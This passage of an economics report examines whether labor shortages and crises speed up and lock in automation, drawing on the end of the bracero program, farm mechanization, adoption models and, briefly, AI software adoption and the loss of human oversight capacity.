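# Do labor shortages and crises lock in automation faster than ordinary economic pressure?

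## What the question asks and what would answer it

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. It usually spreads under gradual pressure, as wages rise, machines get cheaper, competitors install them, and the workforce ages. This report asks whether a sudden loss of workers or a crisis makes it spread faster, and whether the machines then stay for good. California farming shows why people suspect that both are true.

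Cotton growers there took twelve years, starting in 1949, to go from picking 10 percent of the crop by machine to picking 90 percent, as Heinicke and Grove (2008) calculated in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*. The growers had Mexican guest workers, known as braceros, throughout that period. Tomato growers lost the braceros at the end of 1964. The machine-harvested share of their crop rose from 20 percent in 1965 to 70 percent in 1966 and 99.9 percent by 1970, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021).

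The contrast is suggestive but proves little. The two crops need different machines, and the Southeast was never among the regions that relied most on braceros, yet its cotton growers went from 10 to 90 percent mechanized in nine years after a late start around 1960. The question now concerns artificial intelligence (AI) rather than farm machinery. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026) note in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* that many organizations now regard AI as a practical answer to hiring difficulties.

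### Four claims

The idea that shocks lock in automation bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the rest.

The adoption claim is that firms hit by a shock start using existing machines sooner than they otherwise would. The invention claim is that shocks turn inventors toward automation innovation, the creation of new labor-saving technology. Economists sometimes use the same term for both. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel 2017), a study of the end of the bracero program, uses "technical advance" for either. But a shock can produce one without the other. Researchers at the University of California had begun work on the tomato harvester in the 1940s, and it had been on sale since 1961, so the growers who rushed to buy it after 1964 were adopting something that already existed.

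The persistence claim is that the change outlasts the shock. In the strict sense, lock-in means that a technology or arrangement persists after the conditions that brought it in have gone, because going back is costly. Suppose a firm bought a machine during a labor shortage and workers are now plentiful again. The firm is locked in if it would not buy the same machine today at full price but keeps it because the money is spent and the old crew has scattered. If it would buy the machine again at that price, it is keeping it on its merits.

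The oversight claim is that automation introduced in a hurry reduces oversight capacity, meaning the trained staff, time, information and authority available to check automated work, stop it and take it over. This claim could be false even if the other three claims were true. For example, a hospital short of radiologists might install image-reading software and keep enough radiologists to check it. The oversight claim could also help explain why automation persists, because an employer who wants to drop a system may find that nobody is left who can do the job.

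### Shortages, crises and ordinary pressure

A labor shortage, as the term is used here, means that employers cannot fill posts at the wages and conditions they offer. *Tomorrow at work the age of shortages* points out that there is no commonly accepted definition. Wages and conditions matter a lot in this definition, because a firm that pays badly can be short of staff in a town full of job-seekers. *From symptoms to solutions*, a chapter from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, draws on an employer survey in which around 40 percent of transport firms gave long or unsociable hours as a key reason for shortages.

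A crisis is a sudden event, such as a war, epidemic, disaster, recession or abrupt policy change, that disrupts the supply of workers, demand for what they produce, or both. Ordinary economic pressure is gradual change in wages, machine prices, competition or the age of the workforce that firms can adjust to over years.

Labor shortages can be sudden shocks or ordinary pressure. The OECD tracks them by the number of vacancies per unemployed person. That ratio rose sharply in the recovery from COVID-19 and by the end of 2023 had returned to its earlier trend in the United States, the euro area and Japan, but the trend had been rising since the financial crisis of 2008. A shortage that builds up as a workforce ages is ordinary pressure, so a burst of automation in a country with few spare workers isn't evidence about shocks unless the scarcity came on suddenly. The OECD also found that digitalization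 contributed to the tightening of labor markets across 28 countries between 2010 and 2019, so new software in short-staffed industries may be a cause of the shortage rather than a response to it.

It also matters whether a shock takes away workers or customers. The end of the bracero program removed about a third of hired seasonal farm labor in the states that had relied on it most, while people kept buying tomatoes. A recession reduces demand and makes workers easier to find, so any push to automate has to come from something else, such as the need to cut costs. An epidemic can keep both restaurant workers and diners at home. Booms make the effect of a labor shortage harder to isolate, because a firm with many orders will post vacancies and buy machines at the same time, and might have bought the machines even if it had filled every vacancy within a week.

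The answer also depends on how long the shock lasts, or how long firms expect it to last. Buying a machine is risky for an employer who expects workers to return next year, because the employer would lose much of the price by reversing the decision. The OECD suggests that some firms similarly held back from raising wages after the pandemic because they thought the surge in demand was temporary and a pay rise would be hard to undo.

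How long a shock lasts also determines which claims it can test. Any shock, temporary or permanent, can show whether firms automate sooner, but testing for lock-in requires a shock that ends. The United States never revived the bracero program, so farms that still used harvesters ten years after it ended may have done so only because they still couldn't hire bracero workers.

### What a fair test needs

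Saying that a shock sped up automation means comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same places and years under gradual pressure alone. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers have to estimate it, and leaving it out leads to plain mistakes. For example, Willard Wirtz, the US Secretary of Labor who had campaigned to exclude the braceros, credited the exclusion with improving farm workers' pay because farm wages rose nationwide in 1965. A Senate report made the same case for California, Arizona and Texas. But Clemens and colleagues point out that the report also documented similar wage rises in dozens of states that the exclusion had not affected.

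An invented example shows how economists try to do better. Two towns have fruit-packing houses. One town is on a border, and many of its packers commute from the other side. The second is inland, and its packing houses employ local people. One winter the government closes the border. The table gives the percentage of packing houses in each town that sort fruit by machine.

| | Two years before | Year before | One year after | Two years after |
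|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border town | 18 | 20 | 36 | 50 |
| Inland town | 8 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Gap | 10 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| Change in gap since the year before | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the border town's whole 30-point rise counts as the effect of the closure. But the inland town rose 12 points under ordinary pressure, with no closure. Difference-in-differences subtracts the inland town's rise from the border town's, which leaves 18 points. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this arguably the most popular of the research designs used in place of an experiment.

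The subtraction is right only if the border town would also have gained 12 points without the closure, an assumption known as parallel trends. But the inland share also multiplied by 2.2. If the border town's share would have grown by the same multiple, it would have reached 44 percent anyway, and the closure accounts for 6 points instead of 18. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale to the other, and that the method therefore should not in general count as quasi-experimental. The subtraction also assumes that the closure did not affect the inland town. If the rush of orders from the border made sorting machines cheaper for everyone, the inland houses bought more of them too, and the subtraction gives too small an answer.

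An event study makes the same comparison for each period, as in the bottom row of the table, and so shows how quickly the effect builds. The estimates for the years before the event also serve as a check, which Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, describes as a type of placebo test. They should be close to zero, because a border closure cannot affect machines bought before anyone expected it. The zeros in the table are reassuring, but they do not guarantee that the two towns would have followed the same trend afterwards if the border had stayed open.

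Suppose the border reopens after the second year, and we measure again ten years later. If 80 percent of houses in the border town and 52 percent inland sort by machine, the gap is still 28 points and the closure has had a lasting effect. If the figures are 90 and 80, the gap is back to 10. The machines are still there, but the closure only brought forward purchases that the houses would have made anyway. If the figures are 40 and 30, the gap is again 10, but because some border houses have gone back to sorting by hand. The event study gives an estimate of zero in both of the last two cases, so a study of lock-in has to report the percentages as well as the gap. Standard versions of the method also assume that a shock, once begun, lasts to the end of the data. The *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2025) treats shocks that switch on and off as a separate case.

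Often researchers have no border closure to study, only a survey in which some firms report a shortage and others do not. Comparing the two groups is unreliable because they differ in other ways. *The firm side of labour shortages*, an OECD study of employers in 36 countries, finds that low-productivity firms run short because of poor pay and conditions, while high-productivity firms lack particular skills and respond by automating, reorganizing and training. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that affects how short of workers a firm is but should affect automation only through that shortage. In the invented example, it might be the share of each packing house's staff who lived across the border before the closure. A house with many such workers lost more staff for reasons unrelated to its plans for machines. But the instrument fails if the same houses also sold much of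 their fruit across the border, because losing those customers could also affect whether they automate.

Carioli and colleagues faced this problem with German firms. They used the number of employees at bankrupt companies and the number of open vacancies in each firm's district and sector. Bankruptcies release workers whom other firms can hire, but they may also signal weak local business, which could hold back spending on AI regardless of staffing.

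Henningsen, Low and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* that statistical tests can cast doubt on an instrumental variable but can never prove it valid, and that a bad instrument can give a worse estimate than using none. In one comparison they cite, doubtful instruments overstated the effect measured in an experiment by up to 82 percent, while ordinary regression overstated it by 35 percent and difference-in-differences by 22 percent.

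Even an unbiased estimate of 18 points would answer only the weaker version of the question, whether the closure added to the automation that gradual pressure was already causing. The stronger version is whether losing 30 percent of the workforce in one winter leads to more automation than losing the same share over ten years. Answering it requires a third town, where packers retired gradually and no one replaced them.

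### What patents, machines, job advertisements and surveys measure

Studies of automation also differ in what they count. Patents record inventions, so they are useful for testing the claim about invention but hardly useful for testing claims about adoption. Adoption can come decades after invention. According to Clemens and colleagues, commercial-scale machine picking of cotton was technically feasible in the 1920s, but International Harvester didn't begin commercial production of its picker until 1948.

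Counts of machine installations come closer to measuring adoption, but they miss most software. They also don't measure whether a machine is still in use five years later, which is needed to test the claim that automation persists. The share of a crop that growers harvest by machine is a better measure where that data exists.

Job advertisements show which workers employers hope to hire. A rise in advertisements for machine technicians may be an early sign of automation. A fall in advertisements for packers is harder to interpret, since it could mean that machines have taken over the packing, that orders are down, or that the employer has given up looking.

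Surveys can measure adoption, but the results depend heavily on who is asked and how. Carioli and colleagues quote a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 88 percent of firms reported using AI in at least one business function, and a figure of 13 percent of EU firms in 2024 from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In their main sample, only 86 of 2,973 German firms, about 3 percent, count as AI users, partly because the data describe 2018 and leave out firms that had adopted AI before 2017. Their measure of shortage is broad. It combines vacancies that stayed empty, were filled late or were filled by someone without the required skills, and about 37 percent of firms had at least one.

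None of these sources provides evidence on the oversight claim. Even if a packing house appears in all of them, they don't show whether it still employs someone who can spot the bad peaches its sorter misses. Finding that out requires testing the staff, or switching off the machine and watching what happens.

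## Theory: when scarce labor brings in machines and when firms keep them

Economists have argued for almost a century that scarce labor leads firms to adopt machines. John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and land is "itself a spur to invention", and that inventors try to economize on whatever has become expensive. In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used the same idea to explain why technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain. American workers were scarce and expensive, so American manufacturers had more to gain by replacing them. In 2008 Robert Allen explained the Industrial Revolution in a similar way. The spinning jenny and other new cotton machines spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and the machines saved less money.

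But Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, points out that scarce labor also discourages new technology by leaving fewer workers to use it and less profit to pay for it. In the models economists most often use to study growth, these effects are stronger, so scarce labor slows technology down.

### Which technologies scarce labor encourages

Suppose a toolmaker that sells to fruit-packing houses can develop either a better sorting table, which lets each packer sort 10 percent more fruit, or an optical sorter, which needs no packer. If half the packers leave, the market for tables shrinks because fewer people are left to use them. Economists call this a market-size effect. The optical sorter becomes more valuable because the houses have fruit that nobody is sorting.

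Acemoglu turns this contrast into a general condition. Let L be the number of workers and θ the level of technology. G(L, θ) is the output they produce with fixed amounts of land and capital, and C(θ) is the cost of creating the technology. A supplier chooses θ to make G(L, θ) − C(θ) as large as possible, and so keeps improving the technology until the last improvement adds as much to cost as to output:

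∂G/∂θ = C′(θ)

If L changes, θ has to change too, to keep the two sides equal. Differentiating with respect to L gives

dθ/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) / (C″(θ) − ∂²G/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive when θ is at its best level, so whether a loss of workers raises or lowers θ depends on the sign of the cross derivative, ∂²G/∂L∂θ. This derivative is the change in the marginal product of labor (the extra output from one more worker) as technology improves. A loss of workers raises θ if better technology lowers the marginal product of labor, which makes the derivative negative, and lowers θ if better technology raises the marginal product. For example, an optical sorter reduces the output that an extra packer adds, so scarcity encourages a packing house to install one. Better tables increase the output that an extra packer adds, so scarcity discourages the house from buying them.

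One of Acemoglu's examples illustrates the negative case. Output is 3[θK^(1/3) + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)]T^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labor and T is land, and the technology costs 3θ²/2. A higher θ moves work from people to capital. With K and T both set to 1, the best θ is 1 − L^(1/3). If L is 1/64, then θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. If L falls by about half, to 1/125, θ rises to 4/5 and the wage rises to 5. If θ had stayed at 3/4, the wage would have risen to 6.25, so the new machines remove more than half of the wage gain that scarcity would have brought the remaining workers.

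The negative case is less common in economic models than the history of cotton spinning might suggest. In the widely used Cobb-Douglas production function, output equals labor raised to a fixed power, multiplied by a term that grows with technology. The cross derivative is therefore always positive, so scarce labor holds technology back. Models in which technology makes capital more productive allow a negative sign only under demanding conditions. Suppose firms can swap labor and capital fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, so that a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of capital leads them to use 2 percent more capital per worker. The sign is then negative only if doubling both labor and capital on the same land raises output by less than about 41 percent.

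The condition is easier to meet in models where machines take over tasks one by one, such as Joseph Zeira's 1998 model. Firms in these models give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, so they shift more tasks to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Acemoglu finds that technology in these models naturally tends to lower the marginal product of labor (a negative cross derivative), but guaranteeing this result takes an extra assumption, such as a fixed supply of land.

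A nationwide loss of workers can also speed up technology in some industries and slow it in others. The tomato harvester replaced pickers outright, which makes California tomatoes a favorable case for the theory. A program that helps a clerk process claims faster is more like the sorting table, and a shortage of clerks could make it less worth developing.

### What the condition leaves out

Acemoglu is concerned with technological advances, meaning changes in technology that raise net output. In a competitive market where each firm picks its own technology, scarce labor can lead firms to adopt different machines without producing an advance. If the machines that Americans installed in the nineteenth century would also have raised net output in Britain, British manufacturers would have installed them too. The Americans may just have been adapting to having few workers. Scarcity can cause an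 advance only if something was already holding technology back, such as a monopoly supplier's high prices or inventors' inability to charge everyone who learns from them. The claim that shortages speed up adoption doesn't depend on there being an advance. Growers who bought tomato harvesters after losing the braceros automated sooner, even if they would have been better off keeping the braceros.

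Acemoglu's model explains how technology can lower the marginal product of labor even though it has raised wages enormously over the past two centuries. Moving a task to a machine lowers the marginal product of labor today, but the effort adds to a stock of knowledge that makes all production more efficient later. The equations also imply that a temporary labor shortage has no lasting effect on automation. The share of work done by machines depends only on the current ratio of capital to labor, so it returns to its old level as soon as the workers come back. The extra knowledge remains and leaves the economy more productive than it would have been, but it doesn't increase automation because it helps workers and machines equally.

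That result depends on firms being able to change technology freely every period, with no money lost on abandoned machines and no workforce to rebuild. The main theory compares an economy that has many workers with one that has few. It doesn't model time, so losing workers in one winter has the same effect as losing them over ten years. It also has no labor shortages, because firms can always hire everyone they want at the going wage. Under most conditions Acemoglu can treat a minimum wage as equivalent to a loss of workers, but a minimum wage leaves people unemployed rather than leaving jobs unfilled, as a shortage does.

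### When a firm buys the machine

A hypothetical firm can illustrate the role of time. It employs one worker whom a machine could replace. The machine costs 100,000 to buy and 25,000 a year to run, has no resale value and should last forever. The firm discounts the future at 20 percent a year, so a saving of 15,000 every year, starting a year from now, is worth 15,000/0.2 = 75,000 today.

At a wage of 40,000, the machine saves 15,000 a year. Those savings are worth less than the machine's price, so the firm keeps its worker. If the wage rises permanently to 50,000, the machine saves 25,000 a year. Those savings are worth 125,000, more than the price, so the firm buys it. The break-even wage is 45,000.

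Now suppose the wage rises to 50,000 for two years and then returns to 40,000. The savings are worth

25,000/1.2 + 25,000/1.2² + 75,000/1.2² ≈ 90,300

and the firm doesn't buy. The higher wage would have to last at least four years to justify the purchase. Two firms that pay the same wage today can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about how long it will last. If employers ignore a shock that they know to be brief, this says little about how they would respond to a permanent one.

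An unfilled job can give a firm a stronger reason to automate than a higher wage does. Suppose nobody will take the job at any wage for two years, after which the firm can hire again at 40,000. The job brings in 60,000 a year before wages. During the shortage, the machine therefore earns the firm 60,000 − 25,000 = 35,000 a year more than leaving the job empty. Together with the later savings, this is worth about 105,600, so the firm buys the machine, even though it expects the shortage to last only as long as the wage rise that did not lead it to buy.

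With the same numbers, suppose the wage climbs by 2,000 a year from 40,000 to 50,000 and the firm sees this coming. Tying up 100,000 in the machine costs the firm 20,000 a year, so it should buy when the machine would save more than that each year. That happens in the third year, when the wage reaches 46,000. A firm whose wage jumps straight to 50,000 buys two years earlier, but from the third year on both firms have the machine, so the shock changes only the date of the purchase. If a sudden loss of workers leads to more automation in the end than a gradual loss of the same size, there must be some other reason.

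### When the firm goes back to workers

Suppose the firm believes that the wage of 50,000 is permanent and buys the machine, but after two years the wage falls back to 40,000. The purchase was a mistake, but the 100,000 is a sunk cost, so the firm keeps the machine as long as the wage exceeds the 25,000 cost of running it. This is lock-in in the strict sense, because a firm that still had a worker in place would not buy the machine at a wage of 40,000.

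Going back may also cost money. If the firm has to spend 60,000 on finding and training a new worker, that is equivalent to 12,000 a year at its discount rate, and it returns to workers only if the wage falls below 13,000. In general, if I is the upfront cost of the machine, c its yearly running cost, H the cost of rehiring and training, and r the discount rate, then the firm

- buys the machine when the wage is above c + rI
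- returns to workers when the wage is below c − rH

Between 13,000 and 45,000 the firm keeps whatever it already has. Whether it buys a machine depends on how long it expects the shock to last. Sunk costs and lost skills then determine whether it goes back to using a worker. If the firm had known that the wage rise would last only two years, it would have kept its worker. So a temporary shock can lock in expensive machines only if firms think it might last, or if it is severe enough that the machines pay for themselves before it ends.

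Lost skills can keep a firm automated even after its machine wears out and the sunk cost no longer matters. Suppose the machine breaks beyond repair after ten years, when the wage is 40,000. In present value, a new machine and its running costs come to 225,000, and a worker's wages come to 200,000. If trained workers are available, the firm goes back to using them. If it first has to spend 60,000 on recruiting and training, the worker costs 260,000, so the firm buys another machine, even though it would not have bought the first one at this wage.

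Users sometimes abandon machines. Acemoglu mentions Mark Elvin's 1972 account of a sophisticated wheel for spinning hemp in fourteenth-century China. Spinners later gave it up and never used it for cotton, largely because labor was cheap and plentiful.

### The same calculation for AI software

Suppose an AI system does the same job, also costs 25,000 a year to run, and costs only 5,000 to set up. The firm should buy it at any wage above 26,000, so it should have bought it already. A shortage could speed up adoption only by making managers look for software they had overlooked.

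Now suppose the software is slightly too expensive in normal times, with fees and staff time spent correcting errors coming to 42,000 a year. It loses money at a wage of 40,000, but at 50,000 it saves 8,000 a year and earns back its setup cost within the first year. The firm then has reason to buy it even if it knows the shock will be short.

| | Machine | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost | 100,000 | 5,000 |
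| Running cost per year | 25,000 | 42,000 |
| Firm buys if the wage is permanently above | 45,000 | 43,000 |
| Firm buys if the wage is 50,000 for two years, then 40,000 | no | yes |
| Firm returns to workers below, if trained workers are available | 25,000 | 42,000 |
| Firm returns to workers below, if rehiring costs 60,000 | 13,000 | 30,000 |

Whether the firm keeps the software after the shock depends almost entirely on how easily it can rehire. If trained workers are available, it drops the software as soon as the wage returns to 40,000. If rehiring costs 60,000, it keeps the software, even though this costs 2,000 a year more than a worker's wage. A farsighted firm would count this loss before buying. Its gain from the purchase would fall from about 7,200 to about 300, which is still enough to justify buying.

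Cheap software is therefore easier than a big machine to adopt in a short crisis, and easier to drop if somebody can still do the work. The firm can keep a few people in practice, which lowers the cost of going back and leaves it with staff who can check the software. The upfront cost of 5,000 may be too low an estimate, though. If the firm has to reorganize its records and procedures around the software, the cost could be closer to that of the machine.

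### Why uncertainty can delay machines or favor them

Employers in a crisis rarely know how long it will last. Suppose the firm considering the 100,000 machine thinks the wage of 50,000 is equally likely to be permanent or to last two years. Buying now yields an average gain of about 7,600. Waiting two years and buying only if the wage stays high yields an average of about 8,700 in today's money, so waiting is better even though buying now would be profitable on average. The advantage of keeping the choice open is called option value. A firm that takes it into account buys now only if it puts the chance of a permanent rise above 56 percent, compared with 28 percent if it ignores the possibility of waiting.

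Option value also makes firms slower in going back to workers, because a firm that scraps its machine can't use it if wages rise again. Real firms seem to be slow both to invest and to quit. According to *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992), they don't invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and they then tolerate losses for long periods before they close. Hysteresis means that an effect outlasts its cause. By this reasoning, a crisis should delay purchases of expensive machines, though waiting protects a firm very little when the upfront cost is only 5,000. Firms should also be slow to give up the expensive machines they do buy.

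Uncertainty about the workers themselves can have the opposite effect. *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020) models an economy in which robots and workers make the same goods, but an epidemic might keep workers, and not robots, from doing their jobs. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled post learns what it would cost to automate it. If the cost is less than the value of a robot minus the value of the vacancy, the firm installs a robot. Otherwise it advertises for a worker.

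Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data from 1985 to 2018, then made worker productivity more uncertain without lowering it. Households saved more and spent less, which reduced demand for what robots produced and made robots less valuable. But robots also became a safe alternative to workers, and this effect was stronger, so firms automated more. The option to automate also softened the recession. Unemployment rose by 0.48 percent of its normal level, compared with 0.72 percent without that option.

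When Leduc and Liu lowered worker productivity in their model instead of making it more uncertain, firms automated less. Productivity fell throughout the economy and caused a deep recession, which made robots less valuable too. A single firm would have good reason to automate if its workers became less productive but demand for its products held up. A real epidemic both lowers productivity and makes it more uncertain, so the model doesn't show which effect would be larger. It also leaves out the argument that recessions are a good time to reorganize because there is less business to interrupt.

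Leduc and Liu assumed the size and duration of the rise in uncertainty, because their data contained no pandemic. In the main version, half of the extra uncertainty takes more than three years to disappear. When they shortened this to about nine months, uncertainty still increased automation, but by less. A crisis does not lock in automation in their model, because three percent of the robots become obsolete every quarter. Half of the robots added in a crisis are gone within six years, and automation eventually returns to its old level.

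### When other firms' choices matter

The cost of a machine, which the calculations so far treat as fixed, may depend on how many other firms use one. Suppose a valley has 100 packing houses that can lease sorting machines by the year, so none of them has money sunk in a machine. When few houses have machines, a repair means waiting for a mechanic from the city, but when many do, there are mechanics and spare parts nearby. Leasing and running a machine costs 50,000 − 100n a year, where n is the number of houses with machines, while sorting by hand costs 45,000.

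Twenty of the valley's 100 houses have unusual needs and already use machines. With 20 houses using them, a machine costs 48,000 and hand sorting costs 45,000, so the other 80 sort by hand. Then a border closure raises the cost of hand sorting to 49,000, and houses begin to switch. When the border reopens, hand sorting costs 45,000 again, and machines are cheaper only if more than 50 houses have them. If 80 houses have machines by then, a machine costs 42,000 and the rest of the valley switches too. If only 40 do, a machine costs 46,000 and the houses that switched during the closure go back to hand sorting.

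Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It means that a temporary shock can have permanent effects even if no firm has sunk costs or has lost its trained workers. These effects depend on the shock being large and long enough to pass a threshold, so a closure that ends slightly too soon has almost no lasting effect.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) identifies four features of competition between technologies under increasing returns. The result can be inefficient even if everyone chooses rationally. Market shares can become locked in, so that ordinary policies cannot always change them. Knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win. The process is also non-ergodic, meaning that the effects of small early events do not average out over time.

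Lock-in need not be bad, however. When all 100 houses in the valley use machines, each pays 40,000 a year, less than the 45,000 that most of them paid before the border closed. Increasing returns can also keep machines out. The valley had kept sorting by hand because no house wanted to be the first to switch, and the border closure ended that.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea, distinguish three ways the past can shape the present. History may determine which of several equally good options people get. People may make a choice that they later regret but could not have known was wrong. Or they may settle on a worse option even though a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. Only the last is a market failure. The firm that bought a machine because it expected high wages to last is an example of the second, and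 it is right to keep the machine as long as the wage stays above 25,000. So finding machines still in use after a shortage has ended would support the persistence claim, but it would not show that anyone is making a mistake.

### What a faster transition costs

The speed of automation may matter even if the final amount is the same. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two scenarios in which automation eventually performs 35 percent of labor tasks. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in the slow scenario and 4.4 years in the fast one. Automation displaces at most 2.6 percent of the workforce a year in the slow scenario and 8.75 percent in the fast one.

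Displaced workers need retraining, and instructors and training places are limited. If U workers are in the queue and the system can retrain at most Z a year, the number who finish each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

With a very short queue, retraining and finding a new job take about nine and a half months on average. If the queue stays at one year's capacity, they take about 17 months, and if it stays at two years' capacity, about 26 months. Some people leave the labor force instead, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. The slower the queue moves, the more attractive that becomes. A rush of retrained workers also pushes down wages in the jobs they trained for.

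In Levy Yeyati's model, 8.0 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force in the slow scenario, a share based on a US survey from January 2024, and 26.0 percent leave in the fast scenario. Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, so it can still be worthwhile. For faster adoption to break even, full adoption would have to raise labor productivity by 7.2 percent, counting the value of free time to people who stop working, or by 12.0 percent, counting only market output. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the highest estimate exceeds 7.2 percent, and none reaches 12.0 percent.

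Firms have no reason to account for all of these costs. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow scenario lengthens the queue for everyone else, which costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Displacing the same worker five years later costs them 0.46 years. Because employers don't bear this cost, they may automate during the rush even when society would be better off if they waited.

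These figures depend heavily on retraining capacity, which nobody has measured. The main results assume that the system can retrain as many people a year as the slow scenario displaces at its peak. With twice that capacity, the productivity gain needed to break even in welfare falls from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, and with half, it rises to 9.0 percent. With even less capacity it falls again, because so many people already leave the labor force in the slow scenario that faster automation does little further damage. The break-even gain also falls, to 3.8 percent, if 25 percent of tasks are eventually automated instead of 35 percent.

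The model also takes the speed of adoption as given, so it is not evidence that shocks make adoption faster. It applies better when firms automate jobs that people still hold, as they might in a recession or after a shortage has ended, than when they automate jobs they can't fill. A packing house that installs a sorter because it can't find packers displaces nobody, so no queue forms. The model concerns retraining rather than oversight, but it suggests another way for automation to become hard to reverse. If a quarter of displaced workers have left the labor force, a firm that wants to go back to using workers has fewer experienced people to hire, and the 60,000 that rehiring cost in the worked example may no longer be enough.

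## Natural experiments: places that suddenly lost workers

In theory, losing workers can speed up automation or slow it down, depending on which machines are available. To see which happens in practice, economists study natural experiments, events that removed workers from some places or industries but not others, for reasons unrelated to plans to automate. Three events with detailed data are the end of the bracero program in 1964, the Mississippi flood of 1927 and China's travel restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

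### Farms that lost the braceros

No full record existed of where braceros had worked, so Clemens and colleagues built one from government farm surveys held in archives around the country. They measured each state's exposure as the Mexican share of its seasonal farm workers in 1955, a decade before the exclusion. In the late 1950s, braceros made up about a third of the seasonal workforce in the most exposed states, 3 to 4 percent in a larger middle group, and practically none in the rest. With these figures, they could compare more and less exposed states using difference-in-differences.

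Farms did not replace the braceros with other workers. Mexican records show 179,298 braceros leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returning, so very few stayed on illegally. The US Border Patrol caught barely more Mexicans in the next few years than before. The number of domestic farm workers did not rise in exposed states relative to other states.

But the loss was less sudden than its date suggests. Bracero numbers had peaked at about 460,000 in 1956. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, making these workers much less attractive to hire. Early in 1964 the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists warned members that they would soon lose most of their hand labor and had to mechanize faster. Clemens and colleagues get much the same results for wages and employment if they date the shock to 1962 instead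 of 1965.

Wages hardly responded. In a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, the model Clemens and colleagues use predicts a wage rise of about 12 percent if farmers can't change how they farm, and about 3 percent if they can buy more of their usual equipment. The actual estimates are slightly below zero, and their margins of error allow for a rise of about 2 percent at most.

Clemens and colleagues think that machines and changes of crop explain why wages did not noticeably rise when workers left. If some growers of a crop harvest by hand and others by machine, both methods can survive only at a wage that makes them about equally profitable. When workers leave, some growers switch to machines and need fewer people, so the wage stays where it was. Growers of a crop with no machine can plant something else or leave the land idle. A loss of workers can therefore cause a lot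 of automation without any visible rise in wages. They add that their evidence supports this explanation but does not rule out others.

### Tomatoes and cotton

The tomato harvest employed more braceros in 1964 than any other activity, and foreign workers did 26 percent of its seasonal labor. Mechanical harvesters roughly doubled the amount each worker could pick, but California growers bought few of them until they lost the braceros. They then switched almost completely within a few years.

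Clemens and colleagues checked whether the harvester was about to spread quickly anyway by looking at Ohio, the only other state for which they could find yearly figures. Ohio growers could buy the same machine, but the state had never had more than 74 braceros at a time. Ohio saw no similar jump in adoption in the mid-1960s, so a better or cheaper harvester is unlikely to explain the rapid adoption in California. But comparing California with Ohio alone can't show how much of the gap in adoption is due to braceros and how much to other differences between farming in the two states.

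Most cotton growers had switched to machines before the bracero program ended. Machines picked 8 percent of the US upland cotton crop in 1950 and 78 percent in 1964, while growers could still hire braceros. Machines had not spread earlier because growers also needed taller plants whose bolls opened at the same time, chemicals to keep weeds out of the picked cotton, and gins that could clean machine-picked cotton. These were in place by the late 1940s. By 1964 foreign workers did less than 4 percent of the seasonal labor in cotton, so the end of the program removed a far smaller share of the workforce than it did in tomatoes.

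Both cotton and tomatoes mechanized under a mix of ordinary economic pressure and labor shocks. Clemens and colleagues cite a 1963 account of cotton farmers in the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas who turned to mechanical harvesters after the Labor Department restricted their use of braceros. In data on 16 states from 1951 to 1972, they also find that machine picking increased more after 1964 in states that had relied more on braceros. That estimate may partly reflect which states still had room to mechanize, because a state where machines already picked nearly all the cotton in 1964 could not show much of an increase afterwards.

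The contrast shows that an industry can automate quickly without a sudden loss of workers once the machine and everything it depends on are ready. The loss of the braceros mattered most in tomatoes because a working machine existed that growers had not yet bought.

Sugar beets were in between. Growers had harvested them by machine since the early 1950s, and the remaining hand labor was in thinning and weeding the young plants. About 40 percent of US farms had mechanized that work by the time the braceros left. Clemens and colleagues find that mechanization then rose more in exposed states, but their data end in 1965 and cover only one season after the exclusion.

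### Crops with no machine to buy

Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, melons and citrus had no comparable machine in 1964. Clemens and colleagues find that production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell sharply in exposed states compared with other states, and stayed lower for years. Citrus production also fell, but the decline began after 1962. Tomato and cotton production dipped only slightly and soon recovered. Because these are comparisons between states, some of the lost production may have moved elsewhere in the country.

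Farmers without a harvesting machine still found ways to save labor. Lettuce growers became less choosy about which heads to cut and mechanized the packing. But they could not replace the people who did the cutting, so they grew less.

Inventors could respond even where growers had no machines to buy. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2020) tested whether patents increased more after 1964 for crops that had depended more on foreign workers. San compared crops instead of states because a machine invented in one state can be used in any other. The data were 2,563 US patents for harvesting and mowing technology from 1948 to 1985, and San assigned each to one of 16 crops by searching its text for the crop's name.

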